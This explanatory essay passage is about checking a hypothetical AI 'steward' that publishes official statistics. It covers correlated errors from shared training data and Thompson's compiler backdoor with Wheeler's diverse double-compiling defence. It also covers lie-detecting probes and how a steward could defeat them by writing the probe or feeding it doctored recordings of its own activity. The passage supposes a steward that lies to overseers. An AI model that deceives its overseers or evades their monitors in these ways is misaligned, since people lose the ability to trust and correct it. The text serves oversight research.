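Shared training data is one likely reason for such blind spots. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same text, including its errors, and some learn from each other's output. A steward would make this problem worse. If it had published every health statistic in a country for 20 years, an AI from any company would have learned about that country's health service mainly from the steward. That AI might sincerely confirm the figure of 9.1 because it had learned it from 5,000 articles based on the steward's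 reports.

A useful AI checker would therefore need different information as well as a different maker. Parliament could give it the volunteers' counts, foreign records and interviews with patients, and withhold the steward's figures until it had made its own estimate. Parliament could also plant false figures among the true ones and record which ones each checker found. This would show which checkers tended to miss the same errors, at least among the kinds of error somebody had thought to plant.

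### How a second compiler can expose a corrupt one

Programmers once found a way out of a similar circle. People write programs as *source code*, which they can read. A program called a *compiler* translates source code into an *executable*, the long string of numbers that a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and programmers often use an existing compiler to translate the source code of a new one.

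In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how someone could hide a lie in this process:

1. An attacker changes a compiler's source code so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password of his own.
2. He makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
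3. He translates this altered source code once and installs the executable.
4. He deletes both changes from the source code.

Anybody who reads the source code now finds nothing wrong. If they distrust the executable and rebuild it from the clean source code, they have to use the same corrupt compiler they are trying to check, which puts both changes back.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a way to detect this attack. It needs a second compiler that somebody else made. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have translated its own source code:

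1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result won't look like the suspect executable, because different compilers choose different instructions, but it should do what the source code describes.
2. Use that result to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the new executable with the suspect one, digit by digit.

An honest suspect compiler and the result of the first step are both translations of the same source code, so they should behave identically. Given the same input, they should produce identical output. If the suspect executable contains hidden changes, the two executables will differ. (An innocent cause, such as a date stored in one file, can also make them differ, so a mismatch calls for investigation.)

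The second compiler can have flaws, and its maker need not be especially trustworthy, as long as it translates this source code correctly without adding the same hidden changes. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and people could repeat the check with a third compiler. But a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code to find out whether it is harmless.

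Today's AI systems lack several of the conditions this method needs:

- **A readable description of what the system should do.** Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Training produces billions of numbers, and the code that runs the training doesn't say whether the resulting model will be honest.
- **An exact result to compare.** Translating the same source code twice can give identical files. Training a large model twice usually gives different numbers, because of random choices and small differences in how the computers do arithmetic.
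- **A clear meaning for disagreement.** If two compilers that should behave identically don't, something needs explaining. Two honest AI systems can easily give different forecasts of unemployment.
- **A second system without the same fault.** Separate companies can train models on the same text and end up with the same mistakes.

Developers might eventually meet the second condition by controlling every random choice and repeating the training exactly. This would show that nobody had secretly altered the model after training, but not what the model had learned from its data, because repeating the training would reproduce a dishonest model too.

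The method could still protect much of the ordinary software around a steward. People could write short, readable programs to count ballots, draw auditors by lot and compute hashes, and translate them with compilers they had checked. These programs should be separate from the steward, even if it could do the same jobs faster.

### Looking inside the steward

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity while it works. One common tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns to recognise patterns in this activity. To build a lie detector, researchers would record the activity while the model made many statements they knew to be true or false, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe could then flag a possible lie by the steward even when nobody could check the statement, which random sampling could not do.

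The probe is also a source of information, so people have to ask who built it. If the steward wrote the probe, or labelled the statements as true or false, relying on the probe's results would mean trusting the steward. If another AI system interpreted the patterns, the probe could miss whatever that system missed. And if the steward supplied the recordings of its own activity, it could send ones that showed nothing wrong. An outside team would need its own copy of the steward, its own computers to run it on, and a hash to confirm that the copy matched the version in use.

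The team would also need true answers from a source other than the steward. Jack Lindsey could tell how often Claude noticed an inserted concept because he had inserted it himself. Similarly, the team could instruct its copy to lie about 1,000 facts and count how many lies the probe caught. But a lie told on instruction may leave different traces from one that a steward tells for its own reasons. A probe that caught 95% of the instructed lies might miss most of the steward's own, and nobody would have confirmed examples of those to test it on.

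Even a good probe would leave a lot of work for people with independent information. Suppose the steward makes 10,000 statements, of which 50 are lies, and the probe catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. The probe will raise about 140 alarms, 40 of them for lies. Investigators will have far fewer statements to check, but to find out which 40 are lies they will still have to visit the wards, read the paper registers and talk to the patients.
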